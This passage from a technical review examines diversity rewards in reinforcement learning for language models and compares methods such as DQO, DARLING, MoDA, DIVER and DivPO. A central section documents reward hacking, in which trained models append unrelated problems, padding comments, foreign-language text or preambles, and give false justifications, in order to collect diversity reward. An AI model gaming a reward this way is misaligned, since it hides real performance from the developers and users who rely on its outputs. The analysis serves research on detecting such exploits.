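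The paper proves that, in a simplified setting, this disagreement matches a count-based bonus if each head learns from a different random sample of the data. But in the main runs with two or four heads, every head learned from all the data, in which case the formula gives a bonus of zero. Any disagreement presumably came from the heads' different starting weights, so the theory doesn't explain those results.

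With Qwen3-4B-Base, the surprise bonus raised average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 48.2% to 50.6%. On AIME 2024, pass@1 rose from 20.8% to 23.3% and pass@16 rose from 41.9% to 48.5%, the latter equal to about two more problems out of 30. When the bonus's weight stayed constant, however, average accuracy was the same as without the bonus, and pass@16 was lower on all three tests where it was measured. The best schedule kept the bonus strong early in training and then removed it abruptly.

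The disagreement bonus gave less consistent results. PPO, an older relative of GRPO that uses value estimates, averaged 46.5% without it, 46.6% with two heads, and 48.6% with sixteen. With four heads, pass@16 rose from 33.7% to 45.5% on AIME 2025 but fell from 36.0% to 35.5% on AIME 2024.

### Extra reward for unlikely proofs

He et al. reward rarity only when an answer is correct. They had found that GRPO mostly reinforced correct proofs that were already likely and almost never raised the probability of the rarest ones. Raising those probabilities would substantially improve pass@k when k is large. If a model finds a proof in one of every 512 attempts on average, a 20% relative increase in that probability raises pass@512 from 63% to 70%, while pass@1 barely changes.

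Their method ranks the $G$ answers in a group from most to least probable, starting at 0. With $R$ equal to 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$r_i = R_i\left(1 - \beta\,\frac{G-\text{rank}_i}{G}\right)$$

With $\beta$ at 0.25 and 32 answers per group, a correct answer earns 0.75 if it is the most probable in its group and 0.99 if it is the least probable. Gibberish earns nothing however unlikely it is, because Lean rejects it. A valid proof with needless steps could still earn extra, since longer texts are usually less probable.

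The table shows how many of 9,600 training theorems each method solved with 32 attempts per theorem. The other methods also used a KL penalty five times as strong as plain GRPO's.

| Method | Theorems solved |
|---|---|
| Model without training | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO, two passes over each batch | 8,008 |
| Unlikeliness reward, one pass | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward, two passes | 8,065 |

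The unlikeliness reward greatly improved success when the model had many attempts, but slightly reduced it with one or two. A stronger KL penalty alone prevented the decline below the starting model but improved on it only a little. A second training pass over the same proofs also helped, because the first pass pushes the likely proofs to their clipping limit, so the second mainly affects the rarer ones. Jin and colleagues found that reusing answers makes entropy fall faster, but they did not use the stronger KL penalty, which may explain the difference.

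In a larger run, pass@128 on 200 held-out theorems rose from 83.1% before training to 88.8% after. On miniF2F, a harder standard benchmark, it rose only from 49.2% to 50.6%, slightly below the 51.2% of DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning model.

### Training on pass@k directly

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, don't measure novelty at all. They treat k answers as one set, which earns 1 if any answer in it is correct. If $W$ of $N$ sampled answers are wrong, the share of possible sets that succeed is

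$$S = 1 - \binom{W}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

A successful set has an advantage of $(1-S)/\sqrt{S(1-S)}$, and a failed set has an advantage of $-S/\sqrt{S(1-S)}$. In the simplest version, every answer gets its set's advantage, so gibberish in the same set as a correct answer gets the same credit. Averaging over all possible sets fixes this. The table shows the resulting advantages for eight answers and sets of four, with the correct answers' advantage first.

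| Correct answers | Ordinary GRPO | Training on pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 and −0.38 | 1.00 and −0.14 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 and −1.00 | 0.12 and −0.12 |
| 5 of 8 | 0.77 and −1.29 | 0 and 0 |

Once five answers are correct, every set of four contains at least one correct answer, so training on that problem stops. The method preserves variety by training less on problems the model can already solve, and it does not reward unusual text.

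Chen, Qin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on logic puzzles. With their method, pass@k kept rising and pass@1 did not fall, whereas ordinary training improved pass@k only slightly. After a further stage of ordinary training, the model outperformed the much larger GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 on those puzzles.

The method could also encourage guessing when there are few possible answers. On questions with four options, a model that picks at random has a pass@4 of 68%, higher than the 50% of a model that commits to one answer per question and is right half the time.

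### Can training reach solutions the base model lacked?

Papers from 2026 still disagree on this question. *AGPO* (2026) accepts the conclusion of Yue and colleagues and treats the task as finding existing solutions more efficiently without losing any. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) objects that overall pass@256 combines gains and losses. It tracked the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Ordinary RLVR made some of them solvable, both among problems like the training data and on a separate benchmark, but the model lost the ability to solve a growing number of others. Updating the model only on the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

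This shows that a model can gain new abilities even when its overall pass@k falls. It is weaker evidence that the base model had no solution. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 attempts in a row, so some of the problems may only have looked impossible for the base model.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how training could make a solution reachable without teaching any new step. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it completes all 20 in about 0.08% of attempts. If training raises the rate to 95% per step, it completes them in about 36%. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether a solution counts as new when the model could already perform each step before training but almost never completed them all.

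Even if training creates new solutions, it matters which problems the model can no longer solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the problems that the base model solved and the trained model no longer solves. The paper's training method improved pass@1, and most of its advantage came from preserving the ability to solve problems that the base model solved only sometimes. Repeated attempts are useful on these problems, since more attempts add little when the first is usually right.

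The losses may also be partly reversible. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) studied Countdown, an arithmetic game, and separated the choice of an opening approach from the steps that follow. Training changed the probabilities of openings 11 to 16 times as much as those of later steps, and the model could still carry out approaches it had almost stopped choosing. Changing the prompt didn't make it choose them again. Interventions aimed at the opening, such as blending the weights of the model's later layers with those of another version, restored up to 38% of the solution coverage without lowering pass@1. The paper found the same early narrowing in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on standard mathematics tests. The bonuses for hidden states, surprise and unlikely proofs all score the whole answer or its individual tokens, so they may reward a lot of variety that comes after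 the choice of method.

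## How do models collect a diversity reward without being usefully different?

The diversity score for a finished answer usually depends on all of its text, while the quality check may depend on only a few tokens, such as the number at the end of a solution. Let $c$ be the part of an answer that affects the check and $u$ the rest. The reward is then

$$r = q(c) + \alpha\, d(c, u)$$

where $q$ is quality, $d$ is the distance from other answers and $\alpha$ is the price paid for distance. Trying a new method of solution can raise $d$, but it may also lead to a wrong answer and lose $q$. Changing only $u$ raises $d$ with no such risk. A model that can already solve a problem therefore gains distance most cheaply by writing something the check ignores. A KL penalty and a length limit still apply, so the extra text is likely to be short and fluent.

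### Distance without a quality check

*Forty Shades of Blue* tests its method, MoDA, with a diversity reward and no quality reward. MoDA puts a different role number in the prompt for each of the six answers in a group. After this training, answers to the same open-ended request had an average cosine similarity of only 0.007. That is lower than the 0.1 to 0.2 that the *Artificial Hivemind* study found between answers to unrelated requests, though the two papers may have used different embedding models.

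This model averaged 10.7% accuracy on seven standard tests when the prompt included a role number and 61.1% when it didn't, close to the original model's 62.9%. The damage was confined to the kind of prompt that earned the diversity reward in training, so a developer who tested only prompts without a role number would have missed it.

The complete method rewards diversity only when an answer passes a quality test, but some of its results also look suspicious. With the model's reasoning mode on, the average similarity was 0.09. On NoveltyBench, the Vendi score for ten answers rose from 2.67 to 7.63, while the benchmark's combined score for quality and variety fell from 4.90 to 3.39. The combined score should rise when a model adds good new answers, so many of the new answers were probably poor.

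### A second problem after the answer

Chen and colleagues reported the clearest exploit. They trained a small Qwen mathematics model with their determinant reward, DQO, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The quality reward depended only on the final answer, and the model learned to solve the problem correctly and then keep writing. In one example, it works out that Gretchen has 110 coins, then poses a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5 and starts to solve it.

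DQO's formula shows how much such an addition can earn. Each answer's diversity payment is

$$\alpha \log \frac{\det(L + I)}{\det(L_{-i} + I)}$$

where $L_{-i}$ is the similarity matrix without answer $i$. If four solutions are practically identical, each earns $\log(5/4)$, or 0.22, with $\alpha$ at 1. Suppose one of them adds an unrelated problem that lowers its cosine similarity with the others to 0.5. Its payment rises to 0.59, while the others earn 0.28 each. If a correct answer is worth 1, the extra problem adds more than a third of that. When all four answers are correct, this difference is also the only one left for GRPO to reinforce.

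The added problem is ordinary mathematics, so a gibberish filter would not remove it. The model probably needed little training to produce it, because collections of exercises list one problem after another, and a model trained on such text may already tend to follow one problem with another.

Chen and colleagues tried to fix this by multiplying the diversity term by the similarity between the prompt and the response. The model then added text that was loosely related to the prompt. In one response, it correctly calculated that Bobby's lunches and breaks add up to 5 hours, then made up a problem about walking Bobby's dog. The new problem has a confusing condition for when the dog eats twice, which the solution ignores. The response contains two final answers in the required format, 5 and 14. If it earned the full reward, the check must have used the first answer.

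In the main experiments, where a reward model scored the whole response, the exploit disappeared. This is good evidence that the unchecked text was the problem, because the diversity reward had not changed.

Scoring the whole response can still fail if the diversity reward is too strong. The identity matrix $I$ in the formula reduces the penalty for near-copies. On an instruction-following task, lowering the weight of $I$ from 1 to 0.1 raised distinct-4 from 0.69 to 0.96, but the reward model's score fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

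### Comments that no other answer contains

Li and colleagues found a similar exploit when they tested a simpler alternative to their classifier reward. They multiplied the quality reward by the share of an answer's 4-grams, or four-word sequences, that appeared in no other answer in the group. In mathematics, the quality reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose a correct solution has 200 4-grams and 120 of them also occur in other answers. Its diversity, the share of its 4-grams that occur in no other answer, is 80/200, or 0.40. If the model adds a comment with 300 new 4-grams, diversity rises to 380/500, or 0.76, and the reward nearly doubles. Multiplying diversity by correctness gives wrong answers no reward, but it doesn't stop the model from padding correct ones.

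In the printed example, the trained model gives 8 as the final answer to a geometry problem, then discusses which parts were hard, what it learned, what similar problems might look like and how difficult the problem would be in a competition. The model also wrote text in other languages, which would share almost no 4-grams with English solutions.

Single-attempt accuracy averaged 22.49% across four competition mathematics tests, compared with 23.40% after training without a diversity reward. The extra text can't make a correct answer wrong, so something else must have lowered accuracy. Training may have reinforced longer comments rather than better solutions.

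Average pass@128 rose instead, from 53.42% to 54.46%, but this doesn't show that the reward helped the model explore, because the model with the 4-gram reward solved fewer problems overall. The average gives four tests equal weight, although three have 30 problems each and the fourth has 675. The model with the reward gained about three problems in total on two of the small tests and lost about 20 on the large one.

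### Does paying only for correct answers help?

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) anticipates reward hacking because, on hard problems, a diversity reward is much easier to earn than a correct answer. Its method, DIVER, therefore caps the bonus and gives it only to correct answers. These rules prevent a model from sacrificing correctness for variety. But the extra problems and comments in the DQO and 4-gram experiments also followed correct answers, so requiring correctness would not have excluded them.

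One of DIVER's two diversity measures is the share of an answer's formulas that appear in no other answer in the group. If an answer has four formulas and all four appear in other answers, its diversity is 0. Adding four irrelevant formulas that no other answer contains would raise it to 0.5. The cap on the diversity reward limits the gain from this padding but doesn't remove the incentive.

The paper also offers a proof that its bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, but the proof doesn't protect against padding. The bonus is the change in diversity after each new token, following a standard technique called potential-based shaping. These changes add up to the diversity of the finished answer, so if two correct answers earned the same original reward, the more diverse one now earns more. The usual guarantee requires the diversity measure to return to zero at the end of the answer, which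 doesn't happen here.

### Switching languages

*Forty Shades of Blue* reports that quality dropped in some cases when the researchers removed the penalty for mixing languages, but it gives no figure for the drop. The size of the diversity reward helps explain why the penalty mattered. The reward multiplies distances, which range from 0 to 1, by 100, while the language penalty had a weight of only 0.1 for most models. If 0.1 is also the largest possible penalty, an extra distance of 0.001 would cancel it. In that case, the quality test must have played a large part in keeping answers in the right language.

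With GLM-4-9B, a Chinese open model, the researchers saw a severe language problem and raised the penalty weight. The new weight is 100 in the paper's text but 10 in its table of settings. A penalty of 100 would cancel even the largest possible diversity reward, and a penalty of 10 would cancel the reward for a distance of 0.1.

Models can mix languages without a diversity reward. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes English stories with non-English tokens inserted, written by models that had trained on their own assessments of quality. In the same paper, a baseline that trained a Qwen model with written grading criteria raised its repetition score from 11.51 to 13.58. To attribute language switching to a diversity reward, researchers would need to compare the same training with and without that reward. *Forty Shades of Blue* removed the penalty instead of the reward.

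### Longer answers

Writing longer texts can help a model earn both a diversity reward and a quality reward. The OpenAI red-teaming project found that longer texts have more room to differ, and reward models often score them higher.

Li and colleagues' experiments on ordinary chat requests suggest a milder version of this. A reward model scored the whole answer, and the 4-gram reward did not ruin quality. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, the trained model's answers beat a fixed set of reference answers 66.5% of the time, versus 61.2% for the matching run without a diversity reward. After a standard correction for length, the figures were 53.8% and 52.6%, so most of the apparent gain in quality seems to come from longer answers.

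The 4-gram reward added some substantive variety in this setting. NoveltyBench's classifier counted 3.59 different answers in ten samples, compared with 2.28 in the matching run. But training on the classifier reward raised the count further, to 5.49. The chat and mathematics experiments used different models and data, so they don't isolate the effect of the quality check. They fit the DQO result, where scoring the whole response also removed the crudest padding.

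In *Forty Shades of Blue*, GLM-4-9B learned to begin its answers with needless phrases such as "As a model". The researchers attribute this to the quality reward model, which gave long answers higher scores even when the questions were simple. The length penalty applied only after 512 tokens, so adding a preamble to a short answer drew no penalty. The same reward model also determined which answers qualified for the diversity reward, so a preamble may have helped an answer qualify.

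Removing the preambles raised the NoveltyBench score from 2.739 to 3.302. The model had scored 4.14 before training, so the preambles account for only about 40% of the drop.

### Different answers with doubtful reasons

Some examples pass both the quality check and the diversity check, but readers can reasonably disagree about whether they are useful. Li and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to pick a number between 1 and 100, four times before and four times after training it with their classifier reward. The original model picked 53 every time, and the trained model picked 53, 73, 67 and 53.

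These answers are clearly more varied, but each now includes a long explanation. Three of the four, including both 53s, attribute the number to a cryptographically strong random number generator. That explanation is false, because a language model writing plain text has no such generator. Four truly random draws would include 53 at least twice only about once in 1,700 tries, so the trained model still seems to favor its old answer.

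The researchers give a more favorable reading. When the model repeats a simple answer, it varies the explanation, and they count this as a form of diversity. Their best example is a request for one store that sells leather wallets. The original model suggested Amazon four times, while the trained model suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice. In one Bellroy answer the model emphasized slim designs, and in the other it emphasized photos and information about the leather. The researchers call these answers "meaningfully distinct", and a shopper might learn something from both.

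That argument is weaker for the two 53s, because their explanations make nearly the same claim. The shopper had also asked for a single suggestion without the reasoning, but all four answers included several reasons.

The classifier reward could encourage such explanations. If the classifier labels two answers with the same number as different because their explanations differ, each could earn a diversity of 1 instead of 2/3 in a group of four. This is an interpretation, because the paper doesn't give the classifier's decisions for these examples. The quality reward model may also have scored answers with reasons higher. The examples compare the trained model with the original one, so they can't show which reward produced the explanations.

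### Six books and six cocktails

*Forty Shades of Blue* prints sets of six answers from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. When asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. Given six role numbers, the trained model named *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *The Night Tiger*, *The Midnight Library* and *The Great Gatsby*.

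The paper reasonably presents this as conceptual diversity. The six answers are real books by six authors, and they include a crime novel, a fantasy and historical fiction. But three of the titles contain "Night" and a fourth contains "Midnight", so the model may have varied its answer partly by completing similar phrases. *The Night Fire* also seems a weaker answer to a question about lists of top books than the title it replaced. One set of six answers isn't enough to tell which interpretation is right.

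The cocktail example shows a similar mixture. When asked for a rum cocktail, the original model suggested a piña colada three times and a margarita three times, although a margarita is normally made with tequila. The trained model suggested a mojito and five drinks with names such as "Midnight Mallard" and "Phantom of the Caribbean". All six contain rum, so they fit the request better.

But most of the names appear to be invented, and the recipes differ less than the names do. All six contain lime juice, and three of the five unfamiliar drinks also contain pineapple juice. Much of the remaining difference is in the stories around the recipes, such as one set in a fantasy world called Oasis Prime. These answers might suit someone looking for a new drink, but probably only the mojito would be useful to a person who wanted a name to give a bartender.

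Mistakes can also add variety. When asked for a random reply to the chess opening 1. b3, the original model chose d5 for Black all six times. One of the trained model's answers was 2. d4, which is a move for White. This answer differs from the others because it doesn't answer the question asked, and a measure of distance doesn't capture that this makes it less useful.

### Rewording the same method

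Paraphrase is harder to notice than a second problem or a foreign language because every sentence can be relevant and correct. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) points out that token entropy and embedding distance can make solutions look diverse even when they all follow the same overall strategy. For example, if four students solve a quadratic equation by factoring but use different notation, and a fifth completes the square, only the fifth has used a different method.

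*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) found that training often increased surface variety while reducing the number of different approaches models used. A diversity score can therefore rise during training even as that number falls.

The DQO experiments may be an example. Chen and colleagues tested the unlikeliness reward that He, Fried and Welleck had designed for computer-checked proofs, but they used a reward model to score quality.

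| Training on GSM8K | Distinct-4 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.32 | 87.9 |
| DQO | 0.42 | 91.2 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 0.86 | 80.4 |

Training with the unlikeliness reward produced by far the most varied wording, but the resulting model solved the fewest problems in ten attempts. A model could earn this reward through either improbable phrasing or an improbable method. The table doesn't show which this model learned, but the extra variety did not help it find correct answers.

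A policy can also learn to exploit a language model that judges its approaches. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, a policy trained directly on a judge's rating of approach diversity learned to take advantage of the judge's bias instead of producing different approaches.

An evaluation by Chen and colleagues shows one form such a bias could take. GPT-4o mini gave DQO's short stories a diversity score of 0.8, compared with 0.4 for ordinary training, even though its explanation described the DQO stories as fairly consistent in structure. They showed retired people reflecting on their past and differed mainly in the characters' names and professions. If this judge supplied a training reward, a model could earn it by changing those details.

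### How often do exploits occur?

Several papers describe exploits, but the experiments with the clearest examples don't measure how common they were.

| Experiment | Exploit | Stated frequency | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, final-answer check | Another problem after the answer | None | None |
| Li and colleagues, 4-gram reward | Comments and other languages | "Often" | Pass@1 of 22.49%, against 23.40% |
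| *Forty Shades of Blue*, no language penalty | Mixed languages | "Some cases" | Lower quality, without a figure |
| *Forty Shades of Blue*, GLM-4-9B | Needless preambles | None | Score of 2.739, or 3.302 without them |

Even a common exploit can have little measured effect on accuracy, because a padded answer can still be correct. In the 4-gram experiment, a loss of less than one percentage point could easily pass for random variation. The diversity score would also rise, so the results would look like a success. Li and colleagues recognized the problem by reading the outputs.

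Most of these reports also concern versions that the researchers rejected. Chen and colleagues replaced the final-answer check, Li and colleagues preferred their classifier to 4-grams, and MoDA kept the language penalty. The preambles are the only exploit in the table that remained in a final method. Researchers have more reason to look for exploits when a version performs badly, so the published examples probably understate how often milder exploits remain in final methods.

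Some of these degenerate outputs would be easy to count. During training, a program could track the share of each answer that comes after the final result and the share written in a language other than the prompt's. To count false explanations and near-paraphrases, people would have to read pairs of answers and decide whether the second added anything.

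## Which safeguards make diversity rewards yield useful variety?

The main safeguards against degenerate variety combine a diversity score with a measure of quality. They differ in how far low quality limits the diversity reward, which can determine whether training reinforces nonsense.

### One set of answers under three rules

Suppose a model gives four answers to someone who wants to use up stale bread. Two suggest breadcrumbs in different words, one suggests bread pudding, and one is gibberish. A quality model rates each answer from 0 to 1. An answer's diversity is the share of the other three that differ from it in content, so the breadcrumb answers score 2/3 and the other two score 1. The last column adds a gate, which rewards diversity only if quality is at least 0.5.

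| Answer | Quality | Adding, weight 1 | Adding, weight 10 | Multiplying | Gate, weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadcrumbs | 0.90 | 1.57 | 7.57 | 0.60 | 7.57 |
| Breadcrumbs, reworded | 0.90 | 1.57 | 7.57 | 0.60 | 7.57 |
| Bread pudding | 0.80 | 1.80 | 10.80 | 0.80 | 10.80 |
| Gibberish | 0.05 | 1.05 | 10.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Group average | | 1.50 | 9.00 | 0.51 | 6.50 |

Every rule favors the bread pudding, but adding the two scores with a weight of 10 also puts the gibberish above the group average, so GRPO would reinforce it and discourage both breadcrumb answers. The gibberish overtakes the breadcrumb answers at a weight of 2.55. A developer who adds the scores therefore has to know their relative scales, which can change during training.

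Multiplying and gating keep the gibberish last only if the quality model gives it a low score. If that model mistakenly rated it 0.6, multiplying would give it 0.60, the same as the breadcrumbs. Gating would give it 10.60, almost as much as the bread pudding, because a gate doesn't account for how narrowly an answer passed.

### Multiplying quality by diversity

Li and colleagues' classifier reward, DARLING, multiplies quality by a diversity score like the one in the stale-bread example. The classifier groups the answers into clusters. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with eight answers to each. The table's first column shows the number of different answers in ten samples on NoveltyBench. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to a reference answer, corrected for length.

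| Training | Different answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 2.28 | 52.6% |
| Multiplying, with the division | 3.35 | 51.6% |
| Adding | 5.23 | 53.2% |
| DARLING (multiplying, without the division) | 5.49 | 55.2% |

DARLING, which multiplies the quality and diversity scores, had the highest win rate and produced a slightly wider variety of answers than the model did before training. Adding the scores worked nearly as well because Li and colleagues first rescaled both to the same average and spread. They preferred multiplication because it requires no rescaling or choice of weight.

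GRPO's division by the standard deviation mattered more than the choice between adding and multiplying. The division can magnify noise in reward-model scores as well as a small diversity bonus. Dropping it raised DARLING's count from 3.35 to 5.49. DARLING's win rate exceeds GRPO's by 6.4 points, of which about 3.8 come from dropping the division and 2.6 from the diversity reward.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately with GRPO and DARLING, then tested the models on four mathematics competitions. Average pass@128 rose from 50.17% before training to 53.42% with GRPO and 61.04% with DARLING. Average pass@1 rose from 14.32% to 23.40% with GRPO and 26.91% with DARLING. At pass@128, DARLING beat both GRPO and the untrained model on all four competitions, and it solved about 27 more problems than GRPO on the largest. This is better evidence of useful variety than the NoveltyBench count,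 because the test checks final answers and doesn't involve the classifier.

Multiplication also reduces the reward for solving a problem the usual way. If seven of eight answers are correct and equivalent, and the eighth is wrong, each correct answer has a diversity of 1/7. The difference in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 1/7, so the model learns less from problems it already solves by one method. Training on pass@k has a similar effect.

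### Setting a minimum quality

MoDA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, adds a gate to its nearest-neighbor reward. Its prompts give the model a role number with no assigned meaning, as in "You are role 3", so the model has to learn how the roles should differ. When a user wants a single answer, the developer leaves the role out of the prompt.

The gate's threshold varies with the prompt. Before training, the original model answers each prompt five times, and a reward model scores the answers. If the lowest, mean and highest scores are $s_{\min}$, $\bar s$ and $s_{\max}$, the threshold is

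$$\tau = s_{\min} + \alpha\,(s_{\max} - \bar s)$$

An answer with a score of $s_i$ and a distance of $d_i$ then earns

$$r_i = \mu \tanh\Big(\frac{s_i-\tau}{\sigma}\Big) + 100\, g_i d_i + \text{penalties}$$

where $g_i$ is 1 if the answer reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The constant $\mu$ limits the quality reward, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly it levels off.

Suppose the five original scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The threshold is then 3.5, so an answer that scores 3.6 qualifies for the full diversity reward even though four of the five original answers scored higher. Once an answer passes, quality hardly affects its reward, because with $\mu$ at 1, an extra distance of 0.01 adds as much as the largest possible quality reward above the threshold. Training can therefore push quality down toward the threshold, which may explain some of the results below.

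The model that named 40 shades of blue in 100 samples was Qwen3-8B with reasoning off. A prompting method that has the model write a random string to guide its choice produced only 16 shades. The next table gives each benchmark's own quality score and the average embedding distance between ten answers, before and after MoDA training. HypoBench asks for hypotheses about a dataset, and PreScience asks for the title and abstract of a paper that could follow from earlier ones.

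| Task | Reasoning mode | Distance | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench | Off | 0.224 to 0.470 | 4.58 to 5.47 |
| NoveltyBench | On | 0.258 to 0.800 | 4.90 to 3.39 |
| HypoBench | Off | 0.144 to 0.547 | 4.03 to 3.80 |
| HypoBench | On | 0.164 to 0.875 | 3.93 to 3.71 |
| PreScience | Off | 0.155 to 0.176 | 4.25 to 3.96 |
| PreScience | On | 0.136 to 0.194 | 3.79 to 3.68 |

Quality rose in only one of the six rows. With reasoning on, the distance between hypotheses about the same data reached 0.875, about what would be expected between answers to unrelated requests. A language-model judge still rated those hypotheses 3.71 out of 5, but novelty was one of its three criteria, so odd hypotheses may have gained points for novelty.

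On PreScience, the ideas hardly became more varied. According to the paper, MoDA's diversity depends on what the initial model can already produce. The long list of earlier papers in the prompt may also leave less room for different ideas. The quality score is hard to interpret here because it measures similarity to the paper that scientists wrote next, so a good idea for a different paper would score badly.

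MoDA also raised average accuracy on seven standard tests from 62.9% to 73.2% when the prompt had no role and reasoning was off. More than 80% of the gain came from two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag. The original model scored far better on both with reasoning on, so MoDA probably brought out existing ability.

### Rankings that change between papers

*Forty Shades of Blue* also retrained DARLING on Qwen3-8B, where it performed much worse than in the original paper. With Li and colleagues' recipe, the combined NoveltyBench score for quality and variety fell from 4.58 to 4.00. With MoDA's training prompts, the score rose to 5.24, but accuracy on the seven standard tests fell from 62.9% to 57.9%. On PreScience, the version trained on MoDA's prompts produced far more varied outputs than MoDA, with a distance of 0.541, but its quality score fell from 4.25 to 2.33.

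Both papers also tested DivPO, an older method that trains on pairs of answers, and its ranking against DARLING depended partly on the measure. Li and colleagues counted 4.34 different answers for DivPO and 5.49 for DARLING. In the MoDA paper's test on held-out open-ended requests, DivPO scored higher on embedding distance, with 0.274 against 0.203 for the better DARLING version. DARLING scored higher on a measure that uses a classifier trained to recognize different answers, with 0.430 against 0.410.

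Each paper's own method also did best on a measure that resembles its reward. DARLING's reward and NoveltyBench both use classifiers trained on the same human labels, while MoDA's reward and main diversity test both use embedding distance. According to the main text, the researchers put role numbers in every method's prompts for the diversity tests. If so, MoDA had a further advantage, because only MoDA had trained with them. MoDA still led on the classifier, with a score of 0.472, but by a smaller margin.

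### Rewarding only correct answers

DIVER, the method in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, gives a small diversity bonus only to correct answers. A correct answer receives a reward of 1 plus 0.1 times its diversity score, which the code caps at 0.65, so the bonus never exceeds 0.065. The weight of 0.1 also falls during training. The bonus has little effect in a group with both right and wrong answers. If all eight answers are correct, however, their rewards differ only by the bonus, and GRPO magnifies those differences when it divides by the group's standard deviation. The bonus then determines the whole update, so DIVER probably has most of its effect on problems the model already solves.

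The researchers also tested the bonus without the correctness rule. When they gave it for all answers, or only for wrong ones, answers became much longer and accuracy fell sharply. Adding a length penalty stopped the growth in length, which removed one easy way to get the bonus, but accuracy remained poor, so the remaining variety still wasn't useful.

DIVER improved accuracy, but greater diversity may not be the reason. The next table compares versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with different methods. Wording diversity is 1 minus the average BLEU similarity between answers, and accuracy is the average over six mathematics tests.

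| Training | Wording diversity | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with an upper clipping limit of 0.28 | 0.805 | 40.7% | 57.4% |
| DIVER | 0.702 | 43.1% | 60.8% |
| Control of high-covariance tokens | 0.549 | 41.8% | 58.0% |
| Training on pass@k | 0.441 | 41.5% | 56.3% |

DIVER uses the same clipping limit as the first method, and adding its diversity reward was associated with less varied wording. The paper's other measures, which compare formulas, embeddings and hidden states, rank the two methods in the same order. This may be because the bonus made varied correct solutions more common while other random variation declined. The paper presents the table as support for its diversity metrics, but the table also shows that the most varied model was the least accurate on a single attempt.

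Given 1,024 attempts per problem (pass@1024), DIVER solved 86.7% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 80.0% for the untrained model. The exam has 30 problems, so the difference is two problems.

### Choosing which answers to compare

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, introduced DivPO, which avoids combining the scores at all. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs consisting of a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. The loss is

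$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Minimizing the loss makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO usually takes the answers with the highest and lowest rewards. DivPO instead chooses the most diverse answer near the top of the reward range and rejects the least diverse one near the bottom. A setting $\rho$ determines how much of the range counts as near.

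With $\rho$ at 20%, the pair in the stale-bread example would be the bread pudding and the gibberish, so the two breadcrumb answers would have no direct effect on the update. Gibberish can't be the chosen answer, however different it is, unless the reward model overrates it.

In the first experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model invented people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in a fixed data format. Lanchantin and colleagues took 10,000 samples and divided the number of unique entries by the number of valid outputs. This share, averaged over the three fields, was 24.07% before training, 8.54% after DPO and 54.14% after DivPO. Both training methods were used in versions that generated new answers throughout training. The share of outputs in the right format rose from 45.51% to 99.80% with DivPO. The base model's diversity figure is inflated because it produced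 fewer valid outputs, and a smaller set contains proportionally fewer repeats.

The quality rule in this task checked only the format, so an invented name or a nonexistent city would have earned full marks. A rule that favors rare words would tend to select such answers. A separate reward model rated the outputs about as highly as before, but the researchers didn't report how many of the names and cities were real.

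They also trained the model to suggest five keywords for a story, then had the original Llama model write stories from those keywords. Raising $\rho$ made the stories more varied but lowered their reward-model score.

| Source of the keywords | Unique words in 16 stories | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 766 | 0.161 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.164 |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 1% | 709 | 0.164 |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 10% | 737 | 0.163 |
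| DivPO, $\rho$ = 30% | 814 | 0.160 |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 50% | 921 | 0.153 |

For a story called "The Eyes of the World", DPO produced 31 unique keywords and DivPO produced 58, with the same average quality score. DPO repeated "witness" 11 times. DivPO's list included "prophecy" and "surveillance", which suggest different plots, but also "ennui" and "aesthete", whose connection to the title is less obvious.

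### What happens when the checks weaken

DQO, the determinant method of Chen and colleagues, adds its two scores, so it shows how much the price of diversity matters. The identity matrix $I$ in its formula keeps that price low. If its weight is $\gamma$ and the price is $\alpha$, replacing a copy with an unrelated answer in a group of two earns

$$\alpha\log\frac{(1+\gamma)^2}{(1+\gamma)^2-1}$$

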